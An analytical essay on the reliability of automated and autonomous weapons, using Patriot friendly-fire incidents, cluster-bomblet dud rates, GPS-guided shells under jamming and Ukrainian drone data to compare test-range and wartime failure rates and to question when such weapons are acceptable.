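The Defense Science Board rated Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. Patriot engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas it defended, and the board counted eight engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable success.

It also found three weaknesses behind the friendly-fire incidents. The encrypted IFF had performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises. Links to other air defence systems were so weak that a battery could be "very much alone". The largely automatic operation suited a heavy missile attack, but this war involved more than 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile.

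The board pointed out that coalition aircraft made 41,000 flights past some 60 Patriot units, so the units could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. Suppose they made two million observations, each with a one-in-a-million chance of leading to a wrong engagement. There would be two wrong engagements on average, and an 86% chance of at least one. By the 3/n rule, testers would need three million observations without a failure to show that the error rate was no higher than one in a million.

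Patriot's record looks much worse when the same two shootdowns are measured as a share of its engagements. It fired at nine missiles and two friendly aircraft, so 18% of its engagements were against its own side, a rate Army investigators called unacceptable. (*Machine Failing* gives 25%, or three out of 12, because it includes the F-16, which Patriot did not fire at.) Patriot very rarely mistook a friendly aircraft for a missile, but there were so few real missiles that two mistakes made up a large share of its engagements.

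The board recommended fixing the IFF, giving operators more control, and setting up safe corridors for returning aircraft. The corridors work like the fence around a factory robot. They reduce the number of friendly aircraft the system has to classify correctly, whether or not its software improves.

### How much a supervisor adds

Scharre describes the Tornado's loss as the failure of three independent safeguards: the software's classification, the IFF and the human operator. If each failed independently once in 100 times, all three would fail together once in a million. But if the crew trusted the software so much that they approved 95% of its wrong classifications, all three would fail together about once in 10,500, even though a person would still be approving every shot.

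The first two safeguards weren't independent either, because one faulty transponder weakened both. According to the Ministry of Defence, the software treated a missing IFF reply as one sign of a hostile missile, and a correct reply would have prevented the wrong classification.

Army investigators criticised a culture of "trusting the system without question". Hawley thinks that people are bad at supervising automation in any case, because it requires them to stay alert for long periods when nothing happens. He quotes an Army general's description of the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." In his view, an automated weapon with a poorly trained crew is fully automated in practice. He is no longer sure that any training would be adequate.

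After 2003, the Army added checks on decisions to fire and taught trainees to question the software's classifications. But Hawley reported in 2017 that similar incidents still occurred in tests of new Patriot software, especially when events departed from the script.

People can also misread correct information from a machine. In 1988 the American cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people aboard. *Machine Failing* recounts that the ship's Aegis combat system correctly showed the airliner climbing, but the crew reported that it was descending towards them, as an attacking aircraft might. The display didn't show how fast an aircraft's altitude was changing, so operators had to work it out during combat by comparing readings taken at different times.

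A supervisor is most useful when they have information the machine lacks and enough time to use it. The Patriot crew in Kuwait had a minute and hardly any outside information, so they had little reason to overrule the software. Extra time isn't enough if the supervisor misjudges the scene, as the Waymo remote assistant did when they failed to recognise an active school bus.

### Faults that every copy shares

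Scharre, who helped write Pentagon policy on autonomous weapons, assumes in his paper that such a weapon works properly in most conditions. He defines its damage potential as the harm it could do in the remaining cases before a person could stop it. This depends on the weapon's warhead, ammunition, range and speed of fire, and on how long it takes somebody to notice the fault and intervene.

He compares four anti-radar weapons that could all use the same seeker. The HARM missile flies for about four and a half minutes towards a radar that its operator has chosen. The Harpy drone can search a wide area for more than two and a half hours, over 30 times as long, but can hit only one target. A hypothetical reusable drone with several missiles could attack one wrong target after another until it had fired them all. If a person had to approve each shot, that person could stop the drone after the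 first mistake. The seeker might make errors at the same rate in all four weapons, but the harm would be very different.

A software fault also affects every copy of the weapon. Scharre cites a retired general's account of eight F-22 fighters whose computers all shut down as they crossed the International Date Line. Human operators are more varied, and Scharre thinks it extremely unlikely that thousands of them would make exactly the same mistake.

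Suppose two armies each have 100 air defence units, and every unit meets the same unusual situation once, such as a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder. In the first army, the crews decide separately, and each has a 1% chance of firing wrongly. In the second, all the units use the same software, which has a 1% chance of containing a fault that makes it fire in that situation.

| | 100 separate crews | 100 copies of the software |
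|---|---|---|
| Average number of wrong engagements | 1 | 1 |
| Chance of none | 37% | 99% |
| Chance of five or more | 0.3% | 1% |
| Chance of 100 | Practically zero | 1% |

The averages are the same, but the army with shared software will usually have a clean record and, very rarely, a disaster. A clean record is therefore less reassuring about the software than about the crews.

Supervisors can still limit the damage from a shared fault if the units don't all meet the situation at the same moment. Suppose each of the 100 units meets it once a day, at random times. If headquarters takes six hours to notice the first error and switch every unit off, the units will make about 25 more wrong engagements. If it takes ten minutes, they will probably make at most one more.

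The Patriot record only partly fits this example. All the batteries had similar software, but they didn't all face the same situation, because the false missile tracks appeared only where radars stood close together and followed the same aircraft. A Washington Post report copied in the AI Incident Database attributes the error that destroyed the F/A-18 to operators at two batteries, so the error spread beyond one unit, but it did not make all 60 units fire.

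The example also makes human crews look better than they are, because crews with the same training can make the same mistake, much as machines with the same software do. The Army had taught all its Patriot crews to trust the software, so many of them might have approved the same wrong shot.

### Two theories of accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some accidents are unavoidable, and called them "normal accidents". They happen in systems that are complex, so that their parts interact in unexpected ways, and tightly coupled, so that one failure leads to the next before anyone can react.

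Perrow's main example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, which Scharre retells. Moisture from a leaking seal shut off the pumps that cooled the reactor. The emergency cooling didn't work because somebody had left a valve closed, and a repair tag covered the light that would have revealed it. Operators took eight minutes to find that valve, and over two hours to find another that had stuck open. Each fault was minor, but nobody had foreseen the combination. Perrow thought trying harder would prevent many failures, but not all.

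Researchers of the high-reliability school answer that some organisations run dangerous technology with very few accidents. Their examples include air traffic control, nuclear submarines and aircraft carrier decks. Staff in these organisations look constantly for small errors, learn from them, and let the most experienced person decide in an emergency, whatever that person's rank. They conclude that a well-trained organisation can nearly eliminate accidents.

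Hawley says that Patriot units were not high-reliability organisations in 2003 and still weren't in 2017. The loss of the Tornado fits this explanation well, and the failures behind it were obvious beforehand. The Army knew that IFF performed badly in exercises, Hawley had warned about automatic mode 11 years earlier, and nobody had loaded the missing codes.

The loss of the F/A-18 fits Perrow's theory better. Radar interference, a standby rule, automatic mode and an interceptor's seeker combined in a way nobody had planned for. Even so, better training could have taught the officer what ordering the launchers to ready would do.

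*Machine Failing* blames an earlier stage, the development of the software. Contractors usually develop military software in a fixed sequence and hear from its users only near the end, when changing the design is slow and expensive. This explains the Aegis display better than either theory does, since one of the system's engineers had argued for showing the rate of climb or descent long before the Vincennes sailed. But late feedback from users doesn't explain why a battery went to war without its IFF codes or communications equipment.

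The US Navy supplies some of the best evidence for the high-reliability school. But *Machine Failing* points out that many of the operations the school's researchers studied took place outside combat, where safety competed with fewer other priorities. The carrier Harry S. Truman's deployment to the Middle East was a harder test. TWZ's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released* reports that the carrier lost three F/A-18s between December 2024 and May 2025, while fighting the Houthis, a Yemeni armed group. An American escort ship shot one down, another fell off the deck, and a third went over the side while landing. The carrier also collided with a merchant ship.

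The losses from the deck suggest that an organisation's peacetime safety record may not last in combat, even on an aircraft carrier. But one bad deployment can't refute a theory, and these losses were not failures of an automated weapon.

Both theories are hard to test conclusively, because Perrow's supporters can say that an organisation without accidents has not operated long enough to have one, and their opponents can say that an organisation with accidents was never highly reliable. A more useful question is how much training and organisation can achieve. The Patriot record suggests that training and organisation could have prevented at least one of the two shootdowns. Neither record supports the stronger claim that they can nearly eliminate accidents in war.

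### Weapons that search for vehicles or people

A drone that searches for and attacks vehicles over a wide area lacks most of the features that make automation suitable for Phalanx. Tanks and tractors can move at the same speed along the same road, so the drone has to recognise its targets by appearance, which an enemy can easily change. It may search for hours and pass hundreds of civilian vehicles. If the software misidentifies one of them, the human supervisor may have only the same image to judge by, and won't have even that if the radio link fails.

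It also has no equivalent of IFF for civilians. Patriot could at least query an aircraft's transponder, though one of its worst failures followed when an aircraft couldn't reply. A farmer's van has no transponder to query. Identifying lawful targets is harder still for a weapon that targets people, because a fighter and a civilian may look the same, and a soldier who is surrendering is no longer a lawful target.

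The air defence record is more relevant to some other weapons. Interceptors that attack Shahed drones have uncrewed targets with a fairly distinctive speed and course, although a friendly aircraft can also match such features, as the Tornado did. Anti-radar weapons fall somewhere in between, because a radar's signal reveals it, but the weapon may search far from anyone who could stop it. Scharre thinks that armed forces could already lawfully use some autonomous weapons against military vehicles, or under the sea, if no civilians were present and the users tightly restricted where and when the weapons operated.

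A vehicle-hunting drone would need those same restrictions that Phalanx has, but a long search over inhabited country rules out most of them. An army that cited the record of ship guns to justify such a drone would repeat the US Army's mistake with Patriot, when it took automatic firing logic designed for the edge of space and used it in crowded airspace.

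## How failure rates on the test range compare with those in war

People can misuse a failure rate by measuring it on a test range and then relying on it in a war, much as the US Army misused Patriot's automatic mode. A few weapons have failure rates from both testing and war. The wartime rate is usually much higher, but the gap varies so much between weapons that testers have no standard correction to apply.

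### What combat adds

An enemy can jam radio and satellite signals or send false ones, hide its vehicles, put out decoys, and shoot at the weapon as it approaches. Crews are tired and hurried, and their equipment may have spent months in trucks and trenches. Testers can reproduce much of this, at least roughly, but an enemy who decides when it happens is harder to reproduce.

Drones fly and see badly in rain, fog and strong wind, for example, and a range test can include some of each. But in war, attackers can choose when to face the drones. *Emergent Approaches to Combined Arms Manoeuvre in Ukraine* (Watling, 2025), a paper from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, draws on visits to front-line units. Watling reports that Ukrainian assaults usually begin at the times of day when thermal cameras work worst, and in bad weather if possible, and that Russian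 commanders also wait for bad weather. Both armies are exploiting conditions in which the enemy's machines work badly, as the army in the fog example did with smoke. A drone's average success rate over a year therefore overstates how much protection it gives on the day of an attack.

An army's own jammers also cause failures. They protect an assault from enemy drones but disrupt friendly ones too, and Watling writes that operations can fail when units don't coordinate jamming with drone flights. In Ukraine, each side also hunts the other's drone pilots, a danger that pilots don't face on a test range. This forces them to work farther back from the front, so their drones can't reach as far beyond it.

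The largest difference is that in war, a weapon's success gives the enemy a reason to defeat it. According to Kyiv Post, Daniel Patt of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, told the New York Times that a new weapon in Ukraine is at its best for only about two weeks before countermeasures appear. This is one expert's rule of thumb, but it means that wartime failure rates should be reported with the date they were measured as well as the conditions.

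### The M85 bomblet in Lebanon

Cluster munitions scatter many small bombs, called submunitions or bomblets, over a wide area. Those that fail to explode, called duds, can kill civilians years later. Israel developed the M85 bomblet because older American ones left so many duds. If the M85's main fuze fails on impact, a second device is meant to make it self-destruct.

Manufacturers and several governments claimed that fewer than 1% of M85s became duds. British commanders who used them in Iraq in 2003 assumed a rate of 0.74%. King, Dullum and Østern (2007), in *M85*, compared such claims with a Norwegian range test and with what bomb disposal teams found in southern Lebanon, where Israel had fired M85s in the summer of 2006:

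| Where | Dud rate |
|---|---|
| Norwegian range, 2006 (104 duds among 9,408 bomblets) | 1.11% |
| Lebanon, site CBU 804 | At least 9.6% |
| Lebanon, site CBU 805 | 11.5% |
| Lebanon, site CBU 601 Alpha | 12.2% |

The Norwegian test was far larger than most weapon programmes can afford. With 104 duds, the 95% interval for the dud rate on the range is about 0.9% to 1.3%, so chance cannot explain why the rate in Lebanon was about ten times as high. Despite its precision, the test was a poor guide to the dud rate in war.

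The way the Lebanese figures were collected can account for only a small part of the gap. Clearance teams only knew about places where somebody had found duds, so they would have missed any strike that left none. An M85 shell carries 49 bomblets. If 1% of them failed, about 39% of shells would leave at least one dud, and those shells would average 1.26 duds each. Someone who examined only those shells would estimate a dud rate of 2.6%, not 10%.

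King and colleagues also left out shells that had opened too low or not at all; including them would have raised the rates. But there were firm figures for only three sites. At another, a clearance organisation estimated 1.5–3% after a brief visit, though it expected a proper search to find more. The rate across Lebanon is therefore uncertain, but was very probably well above 1%.

Conditions in Lebanon favoured the M85. The ground was mostly hard, the weather was good, and trained crews fired from their own territory under little return fire. The failure rate still rose about tenfold, even though the enemy could do almost nothing to make a bomblet fail and no one had adapted to the weapon.

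The guns may partly explain the difference. An M85 bomblet arms itself using the spin of the shell, but too much spin can damage it. In the Norwegian test, the dud rate was 1.47% with the most powerful propellant charge the guns could take. Israel has guns with longer barrels that can fire a more powerful charge. Many of the duds in Lebanon had been damaged by leaving the shell, by spin, or by other bomblets exploding nearby.

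The test also revealed little about the self-destruct device, the M85's main selling point. The device matters only when an armed bomblet's main fuze fails. This happened to 35 of the 9,408 bomblets, and the device failed in nine of those 35, or 26%. With so few cases, its true failure rate could plausibly be from about 13% to 43%. On soft ground the main fuze would fail more often, and many more bomblets would depend on the device.

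A backup is tested only when the primary system fails, and this is also true of a human supervisor who is supposed to stop a drone from attacking a bus. If the drone's software proposes a wrong target in one of every 1,000 engagements, 3,000 trial engagements will test the supervisor's judgement about three times. Testers have to cause failures in the primary system on purpose to learn much about the backup.

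Older bomblets also have a higher estimated failure rate in war than in tests. Human Rights Watch gives failure rates of 3–14% in tests for two American types, the M42 and M46. The centre that coordinated clearance in southern Lebanon thought 25% was realistic for all the bomblets fired there, most of which were these types or the similar M77. That is about two to eight times the rate in tests.

Norwegian People's Aid, a humanitarian organisation that clears mines, published the M85 study and has since re-released it. Its *NOTICE OF RE RELEASE* rejects the claim that any submunition can achieve a 1% failure rate in combat. The study covered only three sites and one type of bomblet, so it can't prove that no submunition could achieve that rate, but it does show that governments shouldn't accept a 1% claim based on a range test alone.

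### Excalibur before and after jamming

Excalibur is an American artillery shell that steers itself to map coordinates using GPS, backed up by sensors that track its movement. It doesn't choose targets, but it has one of the clearest records of what happens when an enemy adapts.

The Pentagon's operational testing office (DOT&E) assessed one version of the Excalibur shell after trials in Arizona in early 2014. According to its report, *Excalibur Increment 1b M982E1*, the shells were 97% reliable. They landed within the required 10 metres of their targets whether or not testers were jamming GPS, and half landed within 2 metres.

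Ukraine's armed forces studied nearly 3,000 Excalibur shells that they fired between December 2022 and August 2023. The hit rate fell from 55% in January to 6% in August, according to New York Times figures cited by Kyiv Post. The Washington Post, in a report carried by the Sun Journal, described a similar drop, from over 50% to below 10%, and said the Ukrainian study attributed it to Russian jamming of GPS. Ukraine stopped using the shells, and Ukrainian officials said the United States stopped supplying them.

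Even the January figure is far below 97%, though the two numbers measure different things. The test office counted shells that worked properly, while the Ukrainians counted hits they could see. If 97% of shells worked in January too, about 43% of the working ones still missed. Some crews may have had the wrong coordinates or programmed the shell incorrectly, and some targets may have moved. Russian jamming may already have had some effect. Ukraine may also have received other versions of the shell, so the comparison with the Arizona trials is rough.

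The fall from 55% to 6% is better evidence, because the same army was counting throughout. Its weaknesses, according to the Ukrainian study, are that crews fired far fewer shells in the later months and that nobody observed where many of them landed. But a small sample could still show a fall this large. If observers had seen only 50 shells land in August, and three had hit, the 95% confidence interval for the hit rate would run from about 1% to 17%, well below 55%.

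Kyiv Post suggests other causes, such as wrong target heights or skipped steps in preparing the shell. These could explain a poor hit rate in any month, but they could explain the fall only if they had become much worse in half a year. A stronger reason for doubt is that guided shells from other countries, including some that don't use GPS, also became less effective, and nobody has explained why.

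The published costs don't quite fit either. The cost of each successful strike reportedly rose from $300,000 to $1.9 million, by which point one shell in 19 was hitting. That works out to $100,000 per shell. At that price, $300,000 would buy three shells, which implies an initial hit rate of about 33% instead of 55%. The hit rate fell by a large amount from either starting figure.

The 2014 trials of the Excalibur shell included jamming, and the shell passed. But they could not include the jamming that Russia would use nine years later, after seeing Excalibur in action. The US directive calls for "realistic and practicable" countermeasures in tests, which is difficult because what is realistic changes once the weapon is in use.

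### Why there is no standard correction

Commanders can't predict how a weapon will do in war by multiplying its test failure rate by a fixed number, because the wartime rate varies between weapons and over time, as The Washington Post's report shows. Ukraine began using JDAMs, ordinary bombs fitted with a GPS guidance kit, in February 2023. Within weeks, jamming was making them miss by between 65 feet and three-quarters of a mile. The makers sent an improved kit in May, Russia stepped up its countermeasures over the summer, and the hit rate reached its lowest point in July. But it was above 60% for much of the year, so the JDAM recovered, unlike Excalibur. Repeated correction, which Ukraine also applies to its drones, evidently helped.

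The GBU-39, a small glide bomb, did better still. Nearly 90% of those that Ukrainian aircraft dropped hit their targets. A version adapted for launch by rocket from the ground was ineffective. A senior Pentagon official blamed jamming and other problems for the failure of an adapted weapon. He did not name it, but experts took it to be this one. He said that soldiers in a fight for their lives will "try it three times and then they just throw it aside."

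The GBU-39's 90% figure may not have lasted. Ukraine received the bombs in November 2023 and its assessments go up to April 2024, so Russia had at most about five months to respond. Ukrainian officials told the Post that they expected weapons that were then working well to become less effective within a year. The 90% could be comparable to Excalibur's hit rate in January.

Avoiding one kind of failure can mean accepting another. Ukraine asked its allies for M26 rockets, which Russia cannot jam because they have no guidance system. The M26 carries M77 bomblets, one of the older types that left many duds in Lebanon.

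### Small attack drones in Ukraine

Many drones in Ukraine are first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot steers into a target using live video from the drone's camera. RUSI's February 2025 report *Tactical Developments During the Third Year of the Russo–Ukrainian War* estimated that 60–80% of Ukraine's FPV drones failed to reach their targets, depending on the pilots' skill and the part of the front.

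According to Watling, drones fail mainly because jamming cuts the radio link, bad weather keeps them on the ground, soldiers shoot them down, or screens and other barriers protect the target. Even a drone that reaches its target may not destroy it. Watling reports that a suitably modified armoured vehicle can survive 10 to 15 hits with repairable damage. If 30% of drones reach such a vehicle, ten hits take about 33 drones.

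Long-range drones do even worse against well-defended targets. Euromaidan Press (2025) quotes another RUSI assessment, in which about ten drones get through out of a salvo of 100 to 150. Each drone costs between $20,000 and $80,000, so getting one through costs between $200,000 and $1.2 million. A drone that the enemy shoots down hasn't necessarily failed, though, because its crew may have launched it to find air defences or use up their missiles. Watling says that large numbers of one-way drones are very good for this but rarely destroy valuable targets.

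### Whether automated guidance raises the success rate

Kateryna Bondar, a former adviser to Ukraine's government, gives a much more hopeful figure. She wrote *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), an American think tank. Euromaidan Press' *We try anything that can kill more Russians* quotes her as saying that automated navigation raises drones' success rate from 10–20% to about 70–80%. The software flies the drone for the last 100 to 1,000 metres, so jamming near the target matters much less.

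*Trained on classified battlefield data, AI multiplies effectiveness of Ukraine's drones* (Breaking Defense, 2025) also quotes her as saying that such systems often need only one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. The two claims agree. If 15% of drones succeed, eight of them have a 73% chance of at least one success, about the same as a single drone with a 75% success rate. This agreement doesn't confirm either claim, because one may be a restatement of the other.

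Bondar's starting point of 10–20% is lower than RUSI's estimate, which implies that 20–40% of drones reach their targets. If the true starting point was 30%, a rise to 75% would multiply the hit rate by 2.5 rather than five. To judge the claim, one would need to know how many flights it covers, what the targets were, and whether the army or the software's makers counted the hits.

Ukrainian pilots whom Watling interviewed in August 2025 were far less enthusiastic. One experienced commander said his pilots would never use automatic lock-on while they still had a video link, because it caused "a massive reduction in effectiveness" against most targets. The prevailing view was that lock-on helped against targets with a regular outline, such as air defence systems, antennas and other drones.

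Both accounts could be right, because they make different comparisons. Suppose a pilot with a working link hits 70% of the time, the software hits 40%, and a drone that loses its link without any software always misses. The results then depend on how often the link survives:

| | Link survives in 20% of flights | Link survives in 90% of flights |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot only | 14% | 63% |
| Pilot, with software taking over if the link fails | 46% | 67% |
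| Software always makes the final approach | 40% | 40% |

The software triples the success rate under heavy jamming, even though it flies much worse than a person. But an army that always used it would lose more than a third of its hits in places where the link usually works. The software would therefore look useless in a range trial without jamming and indispensable in one with constant jamming.

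RSIS (2026), a commentary from a Singaporean school of international studies, reports that analysts counted 130 strikes on Russian supply vehicles in May 2026 by drones that home in on targets partly by themselves and have a range of 30 to 200 kilometres, such as the American-designed Hornet. This suggests the drones are militarily useful, but we can't calculate their success rate without knowing how many were launched. The 130 strikes would mean a success rate of 65% if Ukraine launched 200 drones, but only 6.5% if it launched 2,000.

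### American trials in 2025 and 2026

American trials show how new weapons behave before an enemy has had a chance to adapt. In June 2025 the Defense Innovation Unit tested long-range attack drones in Alaska to see whether they could find and hit targets while testers jammed their signals. Military Times' *Jammed and confused* (2025) reports that only two of the project's four teams took part. The two absent teams involved Ukrainian companies, which were flying their drones in the war. The official in charge said the United States was "really far behind".

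Reuters described two accidents with the US Navy's drone boats that summer. In one, a boat stalled during a test off California, and a second boat ran into it and over its deck. In the other, a drone boat under tow suddenly accelerated and capsized the support boat towing it, throwing the captain into the water. A source told Reuters that software failures and human error were both to blame.

The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that more than a dozen drone boats running Anduril's software had failed in another Navy exercise, and that sailors had warned of a risk to life. It also reported that Ukrainian soldiers had stopped using Anduril's Altius drone in 2024 because it crashed and missed its targets. Anduril's usual defence of its failures is fair for the boats, because trials are meant to find faults, but weaker for the Altius, because soldiers were relying on the drone when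 it failed.

The largest of these trials took place at Fort Irwin, in California's Mojave Desert, in July 2026. About 9,700 soldiers fought a ten-day mock war against an American unit playing the Chinese army, according to Sky News Arabia's *تدريبات في الصحراء تكشف نقاط ضعف الأسلحة الأميركية الحديثة*, a summary of a Wall Street Journal report from October.

The temperature reached about 43°C. Servers overheated, and batteries ran down quickly and would not recharge. Moskovsky Komsomolets' *Учения в Мохаве* (2026) recounts from the same report that soldiers draped T-shirts soaked in iced water over failing antennas, and that an Anduril drone had to land because of the heat. Strong gusts caused trouble, and drones lost contact with their operators behind ridges. Soldiers flew the drones for no more than half their maximum flight time to save the batteries and avoid losing the aircraft.

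Some of the problems came from how people had to use the equipment. Fakti.bg, citing the *WSJ*, reports that the kit for one drone weighs about 13.6 kg, and that soldiers left some batteries behind so they could carry the rest to their positions. Sky News Arabia reports that another drone took ten minutes to launch after its battery had charged, whereas Ukrainian soldiers can launch one of the same size in under a minute.

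However, officials said that sharing data cut the time needed to plan missions and brief units by two-thirds. The division's commander, quoted in GeekWeek Interia's *Wojna przyszłości miała wyglądać inaczej. Test armii USA ujawnił problemy*, said that the new command software did not always work perfectly but had improved considerably since earlier tests.

The failures in these trials had several kinds of cause:

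| Cause | What happened | Did it take an enemy? |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Servers, batteries and drones overheated | No |
| Communication | Drones lost their links behind hills or under jamming | Only for the jamming |
| Software | A drone boat stalled, and boats running Anduril's software failed | No |
| Human | Soldiers left heavy batteries behind, and mistakes contributed to the boat accidents | No |

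Most of these failures would have happened in peacetime. They suggest the equipment was poorly prepared, because desert heat is one of the most foreseeable conditions of war. But hardware faults like these are also among the easiest to find and fix before a war. In an earlier annual report, DOT&E wrote that realistic operational tests regularly find significant problems that earlier tests missed. The Fort Irwin exercise seems to have found such problems. However, its list of breakdowns can't provide a failure rate without the number of flights.

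Opponents with recent combat experience find other weaknesses. Ukrainian drone crews easily spotted and defeated American troops and armoured vehicles in another exercise, held in Germany in 2026, according to Mint's *US and Ukrainian forces went head-to-head in an exercise. Ukraine’s drones won*. The exercise tested units, not the reliability of a particular weapon, but inviting such crews to attack a new weapon's sensors and communication links may be the closest testers can get to an enemy who adapts.

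### What the wartime figures leave out

Most of the people who supply these figures have an interest in what they show. Ukrainian officials told the Washington Post about their confidential assessments in the hope of getting better weapons, which gave them a reason to stress the failures. Drone makers have a reason to play failures down. According to The Japan Times (2024), the New York Times saw only one of the two Ukrainian reports on guided weapons and relied on a description of the other. Watling left out some numbers and the names of units to protect operations.

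Armies also find it hard to count their successes. Watling writes that Ukrainian drones have destroyed only about half as many Russian artillery pieces as public claims suggest, because many of the guns were damaged and later repaired. RUSI's *Iskander*, an analysis of a Russian missile, warns that percentages lead readers to assume a steady chance of interception, when a few unusual events account for much of the data. A weapon may work well until June and hardly at all afterwards, and a yearly average would not show the change.

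The most serious gap in the evidence concerns weapons that choose their own targets, because so few cases are confirmed. Bondar told Nover in *In Ukraine's AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the shots* that "killer robots" had not yet been deployed in Ukraine. More recently, CSIS wrote that nobody had fielded a drone that carries out a whole mission by itself, though Russia's V2U came closest. Older autonomous weapons such as the Harpy do select targets, but they look for radar signals, not vehicles or people.

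The record therefore shows how often fuzes, guidance and radio links fail in war, but not how often recognition software directs a weapon at the wrong thing. Hit rates also leave out what the misses struck, even for the weapons with the best data. By August 2023 about 94% of Excalibur shells were missing their targets, and the published figures don't include where they landed.

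## What failure rate would be acceptable

A shell that misses its target may land in a field or hit a house. People can't judge whether a failure rate is acceptable unless they know which failures it includes and who suffers from them.

| What the weapon does | Example | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | A drone won't launch | The attack is late or never happens |
| Misses | A guided shell loses its satellite signal | The target survives, and the shell lands somewhere else |
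| Gets lost | Jamming brings a drone down on the way | The price of the drone |
| Strikes its own side | Patriot destroys a British Tornado | Soldiers' lives and allies' trust |
| Strikes civilians | A drone mistakes a bus for a tank | Civilians' lives |

Suppose two types of drone each destroy their targets in 700 of 1,000 launches. Of the first type, two drones hit civilian vehicles and 298 are lost to jamming. Of the second, 40 hit civilian vehicles and 260 are lost to jamming. Both types have a success rate of 70%, but the second hits civilian vehicles 20 times as often.

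Designers can often reduce one kind of failure by accepting more of another. *Just preparation for war and AI-enabled weapons* suggests accepting some failures and making sure that a system fails "gracefully", without doing harm. In the earlier example of a drone that hunts tanks, requiring 90% confidence instead of 70% before an attack spares 25 other vehicles but also 150 tanks, or six tanks for each other vehicle. Engineers can calculate that ratio, but not whether the trade is worthwhile.

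A weapon can also do harm while working as specified. *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons* gives the example of anti-radiation missiles, which generally home in on the strongest radio source in their search area and can't tell military sources from civilian ones. If such a missile destroyed an airport's radar, it would have worked as designed, and a careless test report might list the strike as a success. According to the article, the fault would lie with the people who used the missile there.

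A recent case is hard to classify for the same reason. The Los Angeles Times' *U.N. warns of ‘moral red line’ on killer robots* (2026) describes a Russian drone that killed three civilians in south-eastern Ukraine in July 2026. People had programmed it to fly to a particular petrol station, but it apparently selected its final target itself. If so, these may be the first civilians killed by this new kind of autonomous weapon. The software may have made a mistake or done what its makers wanted.

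### When lawful targets are rare

The share of attacks that go wrong depends heavily on how many lawful targets are present. Suppose a drone attacks whatever its software flags. The software examines 10,000 objects in a town, 100 of which are lawful targets, and flags 99% of the targets and 1% of everything else. The right-hand column repeats the calculation for an open battlefield where half the objects are lawful targets.

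| | Town | Open battle |
|---|---|---|
| Lawful targets | 100 | 5,000 |
| Other objects | 9,900 | 5,000 |
| Correct engagements (99% of targets) | 99 | 4,950 |
| Wrong engagements (1% of other objects) | 99 | 50 |
| Share of engagements that are wrong | 50% | 1% |

The same software classifies 99% of objects correctly in both places. In the town, a program that never flagged anything would also be right 99% of the time, because 99% of the objects aren't targets. Overall accuracy is therefore almost useless for judging whether the drone is fit to use in a town.

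For only 1% of engagements in the town to be wrong, the software could wrongly flag only about one civilian object in 10,000. By the 3/n rule, testers would have to show it about 30,000 civilian objects with no errors to support that rate, compared with 300 for the original false-alarm rate of 1%.

A human check helps but may not be enough. If an operator rejects 90% of the wrong targets and 5% of the right ones, the drone attacks about 94 right targets and ten wrong ones, so nearly one attack in ten is still wrong.

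The software's confidence scores can also mislead the operator. If it was trained on pictures half of which showed targets, it may report a 99% probability that an object is a target when, in this town, the chance is only 50%. Engineers can correct for this if they know how common targets are. But if the enemy has driven its tanks away overnight, the drone would make about 100 mistaken engagements and no correct ones.

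Patriot had this problem in 2003, when friendly flights outnumbered enemy missiles by more than 4,000 to one. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* reports that the US Army later required crews to engage aircraft, helicopters and cruise missiles in manual mode, though they typically still engage ballistic and anti-radiation missiles automatically. This sensibly limits automatic fire, but it wouldn't necessarily have saved the Tornado, because Patriot had classified it as an anti-radiation missile.

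The arithmetic supports using autonomous weapons where most of the objects they could attack are military, such as in a tank battle in a desert that civilians have left. It is a strong argument against letting them search a town. Even in the desert battle, the drone makes 50 wrong engagements, and how much that matters depends on whether it attacks burnt-out wrecks or ambulances.

### Whether machines could do better than soldiers

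Soldiers also attack the wrong people, so one possible standard is whether a machine does so less often. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has long argued that uncrewed weapons may become able to behave more ethically in battle than human soldiers. In *Military robotics and the robotics community’s responsibility*, he accepts that they would never be perfectly ethical and says he isn't averse to a ban. But he believes that robots designed to obey the laws of war could save civilian lives. In IEEE Spectrum's *Warfighting Robots Could Reduce Civilian Casualties*, he called a ban premature, because there may be a moral duty to use such weapons if they reduce casualties.

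One good reason to take this seriously is that an army can accept losing a machine. A soldier at a checkpoint who sees a car speeding towards him may have to shoot before he knows who is in it. Larry Lewis of CNA, an American research organisation, quoted by Brookings, says a robot could use "tactical patience" or move closer to find out whether there is a threat. But the army would have to program the robot to take that risk, and might not want to if it were expensive or guarding people.

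People can make mistakes even when their equipment works, as the crew of the cruiser Vincennes did on 3 July 1988. They were fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf that morning when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes’ Crew*, one team in the ship's command centre spent the next 3 minutes and 45 seconds working frantically to sink the boats. The crew mistook the airliner for an F-14 fighter and shot it down.

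As described earlier, the ship's system correctly showed the airliner climbing while the crew reported that it was descending. The Christian Science Monitor's *Stress of first-time combat blamed for downing of Iranian jet* reported that computer records apparently also showed the plane flying much more slowly than the crew thought. Officials quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Sources Admit Humans to Blame in Iranair Downing* said investigators suspected that the stress of a first battle had led the crew to misread the data.

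A program that read the altitude and speed directly would not have made those two mistakes. It might still have fired, because an aircraft that is climbing slowly isn't necessarily an airliner, and the program's rule for identifying attackers might have been too broad, as Patriot's was. The Vincennes crew made their mistakes even though the ship's system was right, while the Patriot crew in Kuwait 15 years later trusted a system that was wrong. Two cases are too few to show which kind of error is more common.

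Several replies to Arkin don't depend on counting errors. Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, describes a mistake he made as a US Army Ranger platoon leader in Afghanistan in 2009. Radio intercepts, his snipers and his machine-gun team all pointed to the same enemy position, so he authorised them to fire. They fired at the wrong location and wounded two Rangers. He thinks AI could have helped by flagging contradictions in what he was told, but he would not let it decide whether to fire in close ground combat. He argues that machines lack the judgement to tell whether a figure in a window is hanging out laundry or preparing to shoot.

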